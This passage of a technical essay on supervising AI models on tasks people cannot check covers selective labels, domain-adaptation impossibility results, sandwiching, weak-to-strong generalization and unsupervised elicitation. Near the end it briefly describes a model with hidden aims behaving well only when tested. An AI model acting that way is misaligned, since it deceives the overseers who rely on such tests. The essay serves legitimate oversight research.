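If the labelled tasks are a subset of the tasks that arrive, the weight is simpler. Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that a task of type *x* gets a label. Each labelled task of that type then has a weight of 1/*e*(*x*), the number of tasks it stands for. Suppose the software company receives requests for 90,000 small fixes, which always get a label, and 10,000 changes to the structure of a database, which get a label once in 1,000 cases. The company has ten labels for database changes, each with a weight of 1,000. If the model is wrong on two of the ten, its estimated error rate on database changes is 20 percent, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The method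 is right on average, but the standard error is large because the estimate for 10,000 tasks depends on ten labels.

If database changes never get a label, *e*(*x*) is 0 for them and 1/*e*(*x*) is undefined. Feng and Tian call the case of an infinite ratio "not fixable in general". The labels are then compatible with any error rate on database changes, from 0 to 100 percent.

Guarantees are also weak when the weights are finite but large. Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that a model's error in use is at most 1/*C* times its error in training, where *C* is the lowest value of *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*). If *C* is 1/1,000, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 10 percent in use only if the model is wrong on no more than one training task in 10,000.

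Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, found that weighting matters only when the model can't express the true rule. If it can, and the training data determine the rule, ordinary training finds the rule and the rule works everywhere. Feng and Tian use linear regression as an example. Suppose some quantity is proportional to a task's length, the labelled tasks take anything up to one day, and the tasks in use take 20 days. The expected error grows in proportion to the average squared length, which is 400 for the tasks in use and one third for the labelled tasks. The company therefore needs 1,200 times as many labels to predict the long tasks as precisely as the short ones. That is expensive but possible, even though the two groups have no lengths in common. It works only because the researcher knows in advance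 that the relationship is a straight line.

### Overlap

Overlap means that every kind of input met in use has some chance of a label, or *e*(*x*) > 0. Strict overlap sets a minimum chance η, which keeps every weight at or below 1/η. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyses the condition for medical and social studies, where receiving a treatment corresponds to receiving a label here. Researchers in those fields often record many features of each person, because an unrecorded feature can bias the result. But the more features they record, the better they can predict who got the treatment, and near-perfect prediction means that some people had almost no chance of getting it.

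The paper proves that this becomes more demanding as the number of features grows. Suppose half of all tasks get labels, every task has between a 10 and a 90 percent chance of one, and the tasks have *p* uncorrelated features. Then the labelled and unlabelled tasks can differ by at most 2.67/√*p* standard deviations on the average feature, which is 0.27 for 100 features and 0.027 for 10,000. Strong correlations between features loosen the limit. Still, a code change has very many features, and it would be surprising if the changes reviewers skip were so similar to the ones they judge.

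A company can test the overlap assumption without knowing any true answers. If every task has at least a 1 percent chance of getting a label, then about 1 percent or more of the tasks in any large group that a program can pick out by their features should have labels. A large group in which only one task in 10,000 has a label would refute the assumption.

If no reviewer can judge a change that took more than *L* hours to make, *e*(*x*) is 0 for all such changes, and overlap fails by definition. In the setting of Lang and colleagues, it fails for all of *T*, because the teacher's abstention is a fixed function of the input. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that cases with no chance of treatment also raise a conceptual difficulty, because it is unclear what their outcome under treatment would mean. This difficulty is smaller for code, because whether a new payment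 database loses payments is a fact even if the verdict a reviewer would reach on it in an hour is meaningless.

One response is trimming, or dropping the inputs that had too little chance of a label. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this generally changes the question being answered. Trimming may also leave few tasks to study. If a program can predict with 99 percent accuracy whether a task got a label, then at most 20 percent of tasks had between a 5 and 95 percent chance of getting one. A developer who reports accuracy only on checkable tasks has trimmed the rest, so the result applies only to checkable tasks.

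The other response is to assume something about the answers. D'Amour and colleagues describe a case where the outcome depends on the input only through some summary of it, so overlap is needed only in the summary. If the quality of a code change depended only on which kinds of flaw it contained, labels on small changes with every kind of flaw would be enough, however long the other changes were. Expansion is a looser assumption of this sort, since it requires links between *S* and *T* rather than shared inputs. Without overlap, any argument that training carries over has to assume links like these.

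### Labels that go missing because of the answer

So far, the chance of a label has depended only on features the company records. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines the worse case where it also depends on unrecorded features, using bail as the example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Judges notice things missing from the records, such as a defendant's manner, and release the people they expect to return. Released defendants are therefore probably less risky than jailed defendants with the same recorded features.

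Reviewers who choose what to judge can create the same bias. Suppose a company records each code change's length, the part of the system it affects and the programmer's experience, and 1,000 changes match on all three. A reviewer opens them all, judges the 500 clear ones and skips the 500 tangled ones. If 10 percent of the clear changes and 40 percent of the tangled ones have a serious flaw, the true rate is 25 percent, but the rate among the labeled changes is 10 percent. Overlap holds, because given the recorded features, every change had a 50 percent chance of being labeled. Weighting each label by 2, the inverse of that chance, still gives an estimate of 10 percent.

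A single correct estimate requires labels to be missing at random, meaning that among inputs with the same recorded features, whether a label is missing is unrelated to the answer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes this and strict overlap to determine exactly how accurate and fair an algorithm can be. Without these assumptions, it obtains only a range. A language model that reads the full text of each change can also see the tangles, which makes the missing-at-random assumption more plausible. But the same information lets it predict almost perfectly which changes the reviewer skipped, which worsens overlap. D'Amour and colleagues describe this tension. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain everything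 the human decision-makers saw.

The uncertainty is mostly about cases that a model would approve and people did not. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the system would have refused a loan that an officer granted, but there were no such records when the system would have granted a loan that an officer refused. Each applicant in the second group would either have defaulted, which counts against the system, or repaid, which counts against the officer. If these cases make up 15 percent of applications and both errors count equally, the difference between the system's error rate and the officers' could lie anywhere in a range 30 percentage points wide. The equivalent in code review is a change that nobody judged and that the model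 would approve, which is the kind of case where a company most wants a model's verdict.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, called contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, has the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the algorithm's failure rate with that judge's. Companies could do something similar with reviewers who differ in how many tasks they accept, but this would extend the evaluation only to tasks that the most capable reviewer can check.

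In medicine, the same problem is called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-attack prediction, traces it to work from 1983 on diagnostic tests, whose measured accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients receive the definitive test. After a cardiac arrest, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery doctors can observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore uses experts' judgements of what would have happened, without trying to settle on one corrected set of labels, but nobody can check those judgements against outcomes. Another approach combines a few careful audits with many noisy labels, but the theory in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows the audited and unaudited inputs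 to differ only in their proportions, not to be of entirely different kinds.

Selection can also perpetuate its own errors. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a setting where a model scores each case and only cases with scores above a threshold reveal their outcomes. If a company lets its model decide which changes get reviewed, a kind of change that the model wrongly scores low never gets the label that would correct the score.

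### What no training method can do

Perhaps a better training method could make up for the missing labels by studying unlabelled tasks. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that this fails in the worst case unless further assumptions connect the two groups of inputs. In their setting the learner receives *m* labelled inputs from *Q* and *n* unlabelled inputs from *P*, and must do well on *P*. Two quantities matter, both relative to a family *H* of possible rules:

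- λ is the smallest value of Err<sub>P</sub>(*h*) + Err<sub>Q</sub>(*h*) for any single rule *h* in *H*. It is small if some rule does well in both training and use.
- *A* is the largest difference between *P* and *Q* in how often any two rules in *H* disagree. It is small if the rules in *H* can't tell the two groups of inputs apart.

An earlier result, which Ben-David's 2012 slides restate, gives a guarantee for every rule in *H*:

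Err<sub>P</sub>(*h*) ≤ Err<sub>Q</sub>(*h*) + *A* + λ

The impossibility theorems show that neither a small λ nor a small distance between the input distributions is enough by itself. For every ε > 0 there are distributions *Q* and *P* such that, for any learning method and any *m* and *n*, some labelling of the inputs satisfies covariate shift and λ ≤ ε, but the learner's error on *P* is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. A second theorem gives the same conclusion when the distance is small instead of λ.

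The proof uses two labelling rules that agree on every training input and disagree on every input in use. The learner's data are the same whichever rule is true. Whatever the learner answers on an input from *P*, it is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its error rates under the two rules add up to 1 and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

A version of one of their examples shows why assuming covariate shift helps so little. Imagine that reviewers judge only changes with an odd number of lines, which are all good, and that the company then uses the model on changes with an even number of lines, which are all bad. The two groups have nearly the same distribution of lengths. Covariate shift holds because no change belongs to both groups, so no change has two different answers. Yet a model that learned from the labels to call every change good would be wrong on every change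 the company used it on. *S* and *T* also have no inputs in common, so assuming covariate shift between them adds nothing by itself.

Reweighting can do harm in this setting. Ben-David and colleagues construct two problems with identical training data. Reweighting cuts the error in use from 100 percent to nearly zero in one problem and raises it from zero to nearly 100 percent in the other.

These are worst cases, and the quality of real code doesn't depend on whether its line count is odd. Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. Their theorems imply that when it works, some fact about the world connects the training conditions to the conditions of use, and the learner or its designer must have assumed that fact. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) shows that well-chosen assumptions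 allow useful guarantees.

An obvious candidate is smoothness, the assumption that similar inputs mostly have the same answer. Ben-David describes a guarantee for a learner that gives each new input the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. With ten features, halving the main term of the error bound takes about 2,000 times as many labels. The guarantee also requires *C* > 0 over regions of the input space, so training must reach every region that matters in use. The slides also report a theorem by Ben-David and Urner that does not assume smoothness. With a trillion possible inputs, a learner can need about 700,000 examples, labelled and unlabelled together, to keep the sum of its error rate and its chance of failure to 25 percent. This holds even if the learner knows a very simple family of rules that contains a perfect one, and training under-represents no input by more than a factor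 of two. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, which are usually easy to collect.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

In human checking, the two rules in the impossibility proof correspond to "correct" and "looks correct to the checker". Let *g*(*x*) be the true verdict on a task and *k*(*x*) the verdict the checker would give. These verdicts agree on nearly all of *S*, because a task is checkable when the checker's verdict is reliably right. They may differ on *T*, where the checker would miss flaws.

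The labels cannot favour *g* because they are the checker's verdicts. A student that learns *k* matches all of them, while a student that learns *g* disagrees with the share α that are wrong. More labels from the same checker do not help. If *g* and *k* differ on a share δ of *T*, any student's error rate against *g* plus its error rate against *k* is at least δ. With δ = 0.30, a student that disagrees with *k* on 5 percent of *T* is wrong on at least 25 percent of it.

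Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, observed something like this in reward models, which judge which of two replies is better. They wanted the models to learn whether a reply follows its instruction. In typical training examples, the reply that follows the instruction is also the one that resembles ordinary human writing, so the researchers wrote examples that separate the two. One instruction asked for the name of an animal that barks, written without capital letters, and mentioned that using capitals would earn 100 dollars. A person might take the money, but the instruction is clear. The reward models often failed on such examples, and the paper concludes that they had learned to favour personas found in internet text. The models were far weaker than current ones, so their failure rate is weak evidence about today's systems. But a more capable model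 can also better predict what convinces people, so greater capability doesn't by itself make *g* the easier rule to learn.

### Tasks without a labelled neighbour

Expansion can rule out *k* if enough links join *T* to *S*. The number of links depends on which tasks reviewers skip. For example, suppose people can check tasks of up to *L* hours, so *S* contains the tasks up to *L* and *T* contains the longer ones. Suppose also that two tasks are neighbours if their lengths differ by less than a factor of two and they are otherwise alike. A task longer than 2*L* then has no neighbour in *S*, because even the longest labelled task is less than half as long.

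Suppose 40 percent of the tasks in *T* are longer than 2*L*, and a student makes mistakes only on those tasks. The mistakes can make up as much as 40 percent of *T*, but their neighbours make up 0 percent of *S*. The expansion condition requires that share of *S* to be more than *c* × 40 percent, so it fails for every positive *c*. The condition can hold only if sets of this size are exempt, which means setting *q* to at least 0.4. But the bound on the error rate cannot be lower than *q*. In the last section's example with *c* = 0.9, the bound was 6.4 percent. With *q* = 0.4 and everything else unchanged, it is 42 percent. More or better labels on tasks up to *L* would not bring it below 40 percent.

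Tasks between *L* and 2*L* have labelled neighbours, but often only a few. If *L* is 8 hours, a 15-hour task is a neighbour only of labelled tasks longer than 7.5 hours. If mistakes on tasks of 15 to 16 hours make up 20 percent of *T*, and only 2 percent of the correctly labelled tasks are longer than 7.5 hours, *c* is at most 0.1. Reviewers who skip long tasks therefore raise *q* by leaving some tasks with no labelled neighbour, and lower *c* by labelling few tasks near the limit. A company with a fixed reviewing budget could raise *c* by spending more of it on tasks of seven or eight hours.

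If tasks counted as neighbours whenever their lengths differed by less than a factor of 100, almost every task would have a labelled neighbour. But a robust student would then have to judge an 8-hour change and an otherwise similar 700-hour change alike, so this would only move the difficulty from *q* into *r*. Labels could instead spread in small steps, from *L* to 2*L* to 4*L*, with the model supplying labels along the way. The section on trials of AI assistance covers this method.

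### The reply from pretraining

The 40 percent floor assumes that some possible student could make mistakes only on long tasks. The theorem of Lang and colleagues requires expansion only for mistakes that a possible student could make, so *q* can be small if no possible student gets short tasks right and long ones wrong.

Whether a student can make such mistakes depends on how it represents tasks. Suppose a student represents a code change by two features: *f*, which is +1 if the change is sound and −1 if it has a flaw, and *l*, the number of days the change takes. It computes *f* + *bl* for some weight *b* and approves the change if the result is positive. With *b* = 0.1, a flawed one-day change scores −0.9 and is rejected, but a flawed 20-day change scores +1 and is approved, as is every flawed change that takes more than ten days. With *b* = 0, the student judges all changes correctly.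 Both weights fit the labels perfectly because every labelled change takes a day or less. If pretraining had produced a representation that contained *f* but not *l*, the student could not have given weight to length and so could not make these mistakes.

Training that penalises large weights will tend to keep *b* near zero if length does not predict the reviewer's verdict. If tired reviewers approve longer changes more readily, *b* will be positive, and a bias that is small within a single day becomes large at 20 days.

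Inputs can also be neighbours if they lie close together in a representation. If pretraining places a flawed invoice fix near a database replacement with the same underlying flaw, the two are neighbours despite their different lengths. The film-review experiment supports this idea, since a representation of meaning extended the labels from 6 percent of the reviews to the rest. Language models' pretraining data includes a great deal about both small and large engineering projects, including how large ones failed, so it's reasonable to expect that some of what they learned applies at both scales. This is the best argument that training on only checkable tasks can still carry over to the others.

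Closeness in a representation helps only if close inputs share the same true answer. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues give a counterexample in which training and use look alike in the representation and the model makes few errors in training, but it still fails in use. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which the training objective of many methods that make training and use look alike is as low as it can be, while the error in use is arbitrarily bad.

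A similar failure could happen with code. Suppose a representation records whether the written explanation of a change is short or long for its type. Short explanations go with good invoice fixes, because simple fixes need little explaining, and with bad database replacements, because the engineers left out the risks. In this representation the two kinds of task look the same, and the rule "short is good" fits every label on the fixes but is wrong on every replacement. The company could discover the error only by getting verdicts on replacements, no matter how many unlabelled ones it had.

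So pretraining can supply the missing connection between checkable and uncheckable tasks, but no measurement on *S* can confirm that it has. The remaining way to test this is to run experiments on tasks whose answers the researchers have kept hidden.

### Which assumption each difference threatens

The five differences between checkable and uncheckable tasks strain different parts of the theory.

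Length mainly threatens expansion, for the reasons in the example above. The size of the threat depends on whether long tasks are made of parts like those of short ones. A long change made of 400 separate small edits may be close to labelled changes in every respect that matters, but one whose parts interact may have flaws that no short change could contain. In the two-feature student, such flaws would not show up in *f* at all.

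Pretraining gives less reason to expect training to carry over to novel tasks, because a model's representations are least reliable for inputs unlike anything it has read. Methods that use unlabelled tasks from the new distribution won't work either, because nobody can collect novel tasks before someone thinks of them.

The theorem on uncovered inputs requires that fewer than half of the labels in each class be wrong, and slow feedback can break this assumption. Suppose a company labels a change "good" if it has caused no trouble within a month, and half of all flawed changes cause trouble only later. Then half of the labels in the flawed class are wrong, so α is 0.5. The bound divides by 1 − 2α, which is now zero, so the theorem no longer applies to flawed changes, the ones a reviewer is there to catch. It may still apply to sound changes. The company could avoid the wrong labels by counting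 only changes that have already failed or have survived for a year, but this would delay labels by a year and leave recent work without any.

A change of domain mainly threatens the assumption that one rule can do well in both domains, which requires λ, the combined error of the best single rule, to be small. A proof is good if every step follows, but a business strategy may follow at every step and still be poor because a competitor does something unexpected. If the best single rule errs on 5 percent of proofs and 20 percent of strategies, λ is 0.25, and the error bound Err<sub>Q</sub>(*h*) + *A* + λ cannot fall below 25 percent. A model that has learned a separate rule for each domain could do better, but then labels on proofs teach it little about strategies.

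Difficulty affects the labels in two ways. Reviewers skip hard tasks, and if the answers to those tasks are more often wrong, the labels are not missing at random. Reviewers also misjudge some of the hard tasks they do label, so even within *S*, some answers that look correct are not. The section on human judges covers how often people approve wrong work. A stronger reviewer would help with both problems and would move some tasks from *T* to *S*.

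The new payment database and the invoice fix share a domain, so a single rule for what makes a code change good probably covers both. But labels on invoice fixes may not be enough for a model to learn that rule instead of another that fits the labels equally well.

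## Experiments that hide the right answers

To test whether training carries over to tasks nobody can check, researchers use tasks whose answers they know. They hide the answers from whoever supervises the training and use them only to score the result.

### Non-experts, a model and experts

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another. The less skilled group supervises the model. They may question it, retrain it or split up the task, but they may not use help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts only judge the outcome. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a textbook, and doctors then grade the advice. Researchers can repeat this cycle while they improve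 a method, but they want one that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to grade a task that people cannot check.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and had five minutes for each question.

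| Correct answers (percent) | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| People with the model | 75 | 77 |
| People with the model, pooled vote | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90 | 94 |

People and the model together did better than either alone, but the experiment hid less than the full design requires. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which showed them which ways of questioning the model worked. Their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percent on average from the first half of the work to the second, so they probably learned little else from the answers. The researchers also dropped one of the five participants on each of the two tasks, leaving four, because the two who were dropped did better alone than the model and so were not weak supervisors. Even at the highest confidence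 the scale allowed, the pooled vote was right on only 81 percent of the exam questions and 88 percent of the reading questions, and without an answer key nobody would have known which of those confident answers were wrong.

### Weak models in place of people

A small model can replace the non-experts, which makes the experiments much cheaper to repeat. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on the true labels for half of a data set and had it label the other half, mistakes included. A much larger model, the student, then trained on the small model's labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels, and they called its accuracy the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

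PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels. In one experiment, an old image classifier called AlexNet, which identified 56.6 percent of the test photographs correctly, supervised a newer network. The student got 64.2 percent right, against 74.9 percent with true labels, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 41.5 percent. A smaller student got 60.7 percent right, against 63.7 percent with true labels, so its PGR was about 58 percent. A less accurate student can therefore have a higher PGR. Nobody can compute PGR for a task without true labels, because the formula includes the student's accuracy when trained on them.

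The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in training computation. On 22 language data sets, students recovered more than 20 percent of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40 percent when supervisor and student were similar in size. They recovered only about 10 percent on reward modeling, the task closest to actual practice because developers use reward models to train chatbots.

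The researchers then added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's own confident answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language data sets from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. On chess, training a chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next, improved results. No method worked on every kind of task. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the experimental design. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents now run experiments to raise PGR.

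It is hard to keep the right answers from influencing such an experiment, because the experimenters have them. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the true labels while developing them, so they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language data sets for the final tests. They also measured how much using the true labels during training could improve the results. Students often became less accurate late in training, as they began to copy their supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when true accuracy peaked raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using the weak labels to decide when to stop. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and do not count it as a method, because a developer without true labels couldn't do it.

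### Research finished after the training data ended

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that were solved only after a model's training data ended. These problems would test the kind of judgement that people supervise badly. For example, experimenters could give an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records of a completed project up to some date, have it continue the work, and compare its progress with what the original researchers did next. Older models would be useful despite being weaker, because more research has been finished since their training data ended.

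This design relies on a model's training cutoff to hide the answers, which doesn't always work. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained models to predict which research ideas would do better on a benchmark, after removing all results from the descriptions. Their main model, Qwen3, has no official cutoff date, so they had to use indirect evidence, such as its poor scores before they trained it, to argue that it did not remember the results. They ran a cleaner test with Llama 3.1, whose data ended in December 2023, on entries from 2024 onwards. They also compared their models with GPT-5 on those entries, but its data ran until September 2024, so it could have seen some of the results.

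*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 work on 36 prediction tasks from published papers. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have seen the papers or their data in pretraining, and that its task documents often stated the published score. A fair test of research judgement therefore needs a model with a documented training cutoff, problems solved well after that date, and materials with all traces of the result removed.

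### What ordinary test sets leave out

Test sets with known answers are often tidier than real work. Burns and colleagues turned their language tasks into yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer, partly by discarding examples from the larger class, which required the true labels. Their confidence term also assumed that half the answers in each batch were positive.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studies three ways real tasks differ from such test sets. Real data may contain a feature that is more prominent to the model than truth, it may have very unequal numbers of correct and incorrect examples, and it may include questions with no answer that the model could give. The researchers built data sets with each problem and tested two families of methods on them. Easy-to-hard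 methods train a model on a simple task with reliable labels, then apply it to a harder one. Unsupervised elicitation uses no true labels and looks for answers that a model already represents internally.

Most of the methods used a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) completes each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", then looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. PCA takes the direction in which the two versions differ most across the data. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The researchers also tested prompting without a probe, including bootstrapping, in which the model's labels from one round serve as examples for the next. For comparison, they gave some probes and prompts the true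 labels.

**Features more prominent than truth.** The first data set contained school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had to identify the right one. The researchers added a remark that a professor had given a particular answer, picked at random from the two solutions. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's remark probably has a larger effect because it provides a second consistent way to answer. A statement and its opposite can't both be true, and they can't both agree with the professor, so a probe that tracks the professor's view fits the CCS objective as well as one that tracks truth.

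The same thing happened with naturally occurring features. In one collection, political statements are labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the researchers asked about correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the leaning labels better. In a collection of news comments, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

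A developer who wants to catch malicious code will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues imitated this with sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. Guessing gives 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. It scored 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version, because it was trained on number comparisons and never used the unequal data. In the mathematics data, unsupervised probes did much worse when every training solution was correct but just as well or better when every one was wrong, which surprised the researchers.

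**Questions without an answer.** The last data set mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value claims that nobody can label true or false. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and scores in the middle to the political claims. Write *G* for the scores of the solutions, *P* for those of the claims, and μ<sub>G</sub> and μ<sub>P</sub> for their averages. The researchers defined

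relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / (½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ<sub>G</sub> − μ<sub>P</sub>)²)

The value is close to 1 for a good method and 0.5 for one that scores both kinds of question alike. All the easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods stayed below 0.6, although some of them had an AUROC above 0.8 on the solutions. If the two averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the political scores have two-thirds the variance of the mathematical ones. The method is then nearly as confident about political questions, which have no right answer, as about mathematical ones.

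Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They combined 128 or 256 probes into an ensemble, hoping some would track truth, and they trained single probes jointly on the easy task and the CCS objective. Only the ensembles of PCA probes favoured facts over political leaning in the political statements. But neither remedy scored above 0.75 on the command sequences when the training data were nearly all safe, and neither solved the overconfidence on political claims.

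Some details of the experiment favoured the methods. The researchers chose to read the layer of the network where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. They also used the true answers to decide whether a high score from an unsupervised probe meant "true" or "false". A developer without true answers could do neither, so the methods might do even worse in real use. The command sequences could also have given the methods an extra clue, because 58 percent of the safe ones and none of the malicious ones contained at least one command written by a weaker model.

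The study has limits in the other direction too. Both Llama models are far behind today's best, they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and the researchers did not test Burns and colleagues' methods or methods that retrain the whole model. The mixture of sums and political claims was also artificial enough that some methods simply separated the two sources. Still, a developer would not notice any of these failures in use, because a probe that measures political leaning instead of factual accuracy still gives each statement a confident score.

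### A task with a known answer is a checkable task

Experimenters can only hide an answer that somebody has found, so somebody can check every task in these experiments, even if the supervisor can't. Suppose a senior engineer with three months can judge a new payment database, but a reviewer with an hour can't. Hiding the engineer's verdict reproduces the reviewer's position well, but it gives little evidence about a system that the engineer couldn't judge either.

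The answer key can also have the same gaps as ordinary labels. Suppose the software company tests a model on 200 past database replacements and counts a replacement as flawed if someone found a fault within two years. If 60 are really flawed but people found faults in only 40, the key lists 20 flawed replacements as good. A model that judges all 200 correctly scores 90 percent, while one that predicts which faults people will notice scores 100 percent. An expert panel's verdicts can have the same problem. In 1880, a panel of leading physicists would have marked the claim that the luminiferous aether exists as correct.

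Finished research is also a selected sample, since unsolved problems have no answer to hide. In an AI safety example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it learns to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. If nobody can judge such designs, the only alternative Bowkis and colleagues see is a theory good enough to predict how models generalize.

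Researchers could instead widen the gap between supervisor and student step by step and extrapolate the trend beyond the point where answers exist. But the trends Burns and colleagues found depend on the task. For a given supervisor, PGR rose with student size on language tasks and fell on chess puzzles, so someone who had seen only the language results would have made the wrong forecast for chess.

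### Answers in the training data and the wrong kind of mistake

A student may also do well because it has seen the answers, or very similar ones, in pretraining. Burns and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4's training data contained simple science questions like those in one of their data sets. They point out that this may make their results too optimistic, because future models may have abilities that their training text never demonstrated, and these may be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment was a check on this, because its students had learned to represent images without any labels. They still recovered roughly 40 to 60 percent of the gap. This is good evidence that students can do better than their supervisors without having seen the answers, though only for identifying objects in photographs, which people can check at a glance.

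A small model's mistakes may also be unlike a person's. GPT-4 was not trained to imitate GPT-2, whereas future models, trained on human writing, will probably predict people's mistakes well and may therefore copy them. Burns and colleagues used artificial supervisors to test how much it matters whether a student can imitate the mistakes. Some supervisors made random mistakes, which a student can't predict, and others used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could imitate them perfectly. Students generally outperformed their supervisor by more when its mistakes were hard to imitate. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but that may not hold when the supervisor is a person.

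Later work also suggests that results depend on the particular pair of models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates whether complementary knowledge, meaning that each model knows things the other doesn't, explains how a student with 60 percent accuracy can reach 75 percent by learning from a supervisor with 70 percent. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which mistakes a student inherits depends on how the two models' internal representations overlap. A PGR measured with a small model as supervisor therefore might not hold for a human one. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this directly, for example by having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest available models.

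### What passing or failing is worth

Despite these problems, hidden-answer tests are the only kind of experiment that measures how well supervision works when the supervisor can't judge the answers. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research, Ansh recommends using these tests to compare strengthening the supervisor with helping the student generalize from a weak one, two approaches that researchers usually study separately.

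The same post replies to the objection that all such tasks are checkable by arguing that tasks people can check are not necessarily easier than ones they can't. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as AI safety research, and people may be better at judging the protocols only because they have worked on cryptography for longer. Experimenters could therefore choose checkable fields that resemble the uncheckable one in difficulty and other ways, and run the test on the model they plan to use. But Ansh warns that a model could probably tell such a field from the uncheckable one, so a model with hidden aims might behave well only in the test.

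A failed test is also more informative than a passed one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a method has a 50 percent chance of working on real uncheckable tasks. Suppose also that a method that works on them passes the hidden-answer test 95 percent of the time, and that one that doesn't still passes 60 percent of the time because the test is easier than the real tasks. A pass then raises the chance that the method works from 50 to only 61 percent, while a failure lowers it to 11 percent.

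A method may sometimes fail because the test is artificial, as with the mixture of sums and political claims, but the developer then needs some other reason to trust the method. Passing a harder test set is stronger evidence that a method works. If professors' remarks, unequal data and unanswerable questions cut the pass rate of bad methods from 60 to 20 percent, and good methods still pass 95 percent of the time, a pass would raise the chance that the method works to 83 percent.

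## Experiments that train on easy tasks and test on hard ones

Researchers can readily test easy-to-hard generalization because many datasets include an answer and a difficulty rating for every question. They train on the easy questions (*S*) and use the answers to the hard ones (*T*) only for scoring. Early experiments gave encouraging results, but later ones did not, mostly because they defined "hard" differently and compared the trained model with a different baseline.

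### Easy questions as training data

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested a model on hard questions after showing it no examples, easy examples or hard examples. They measured the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

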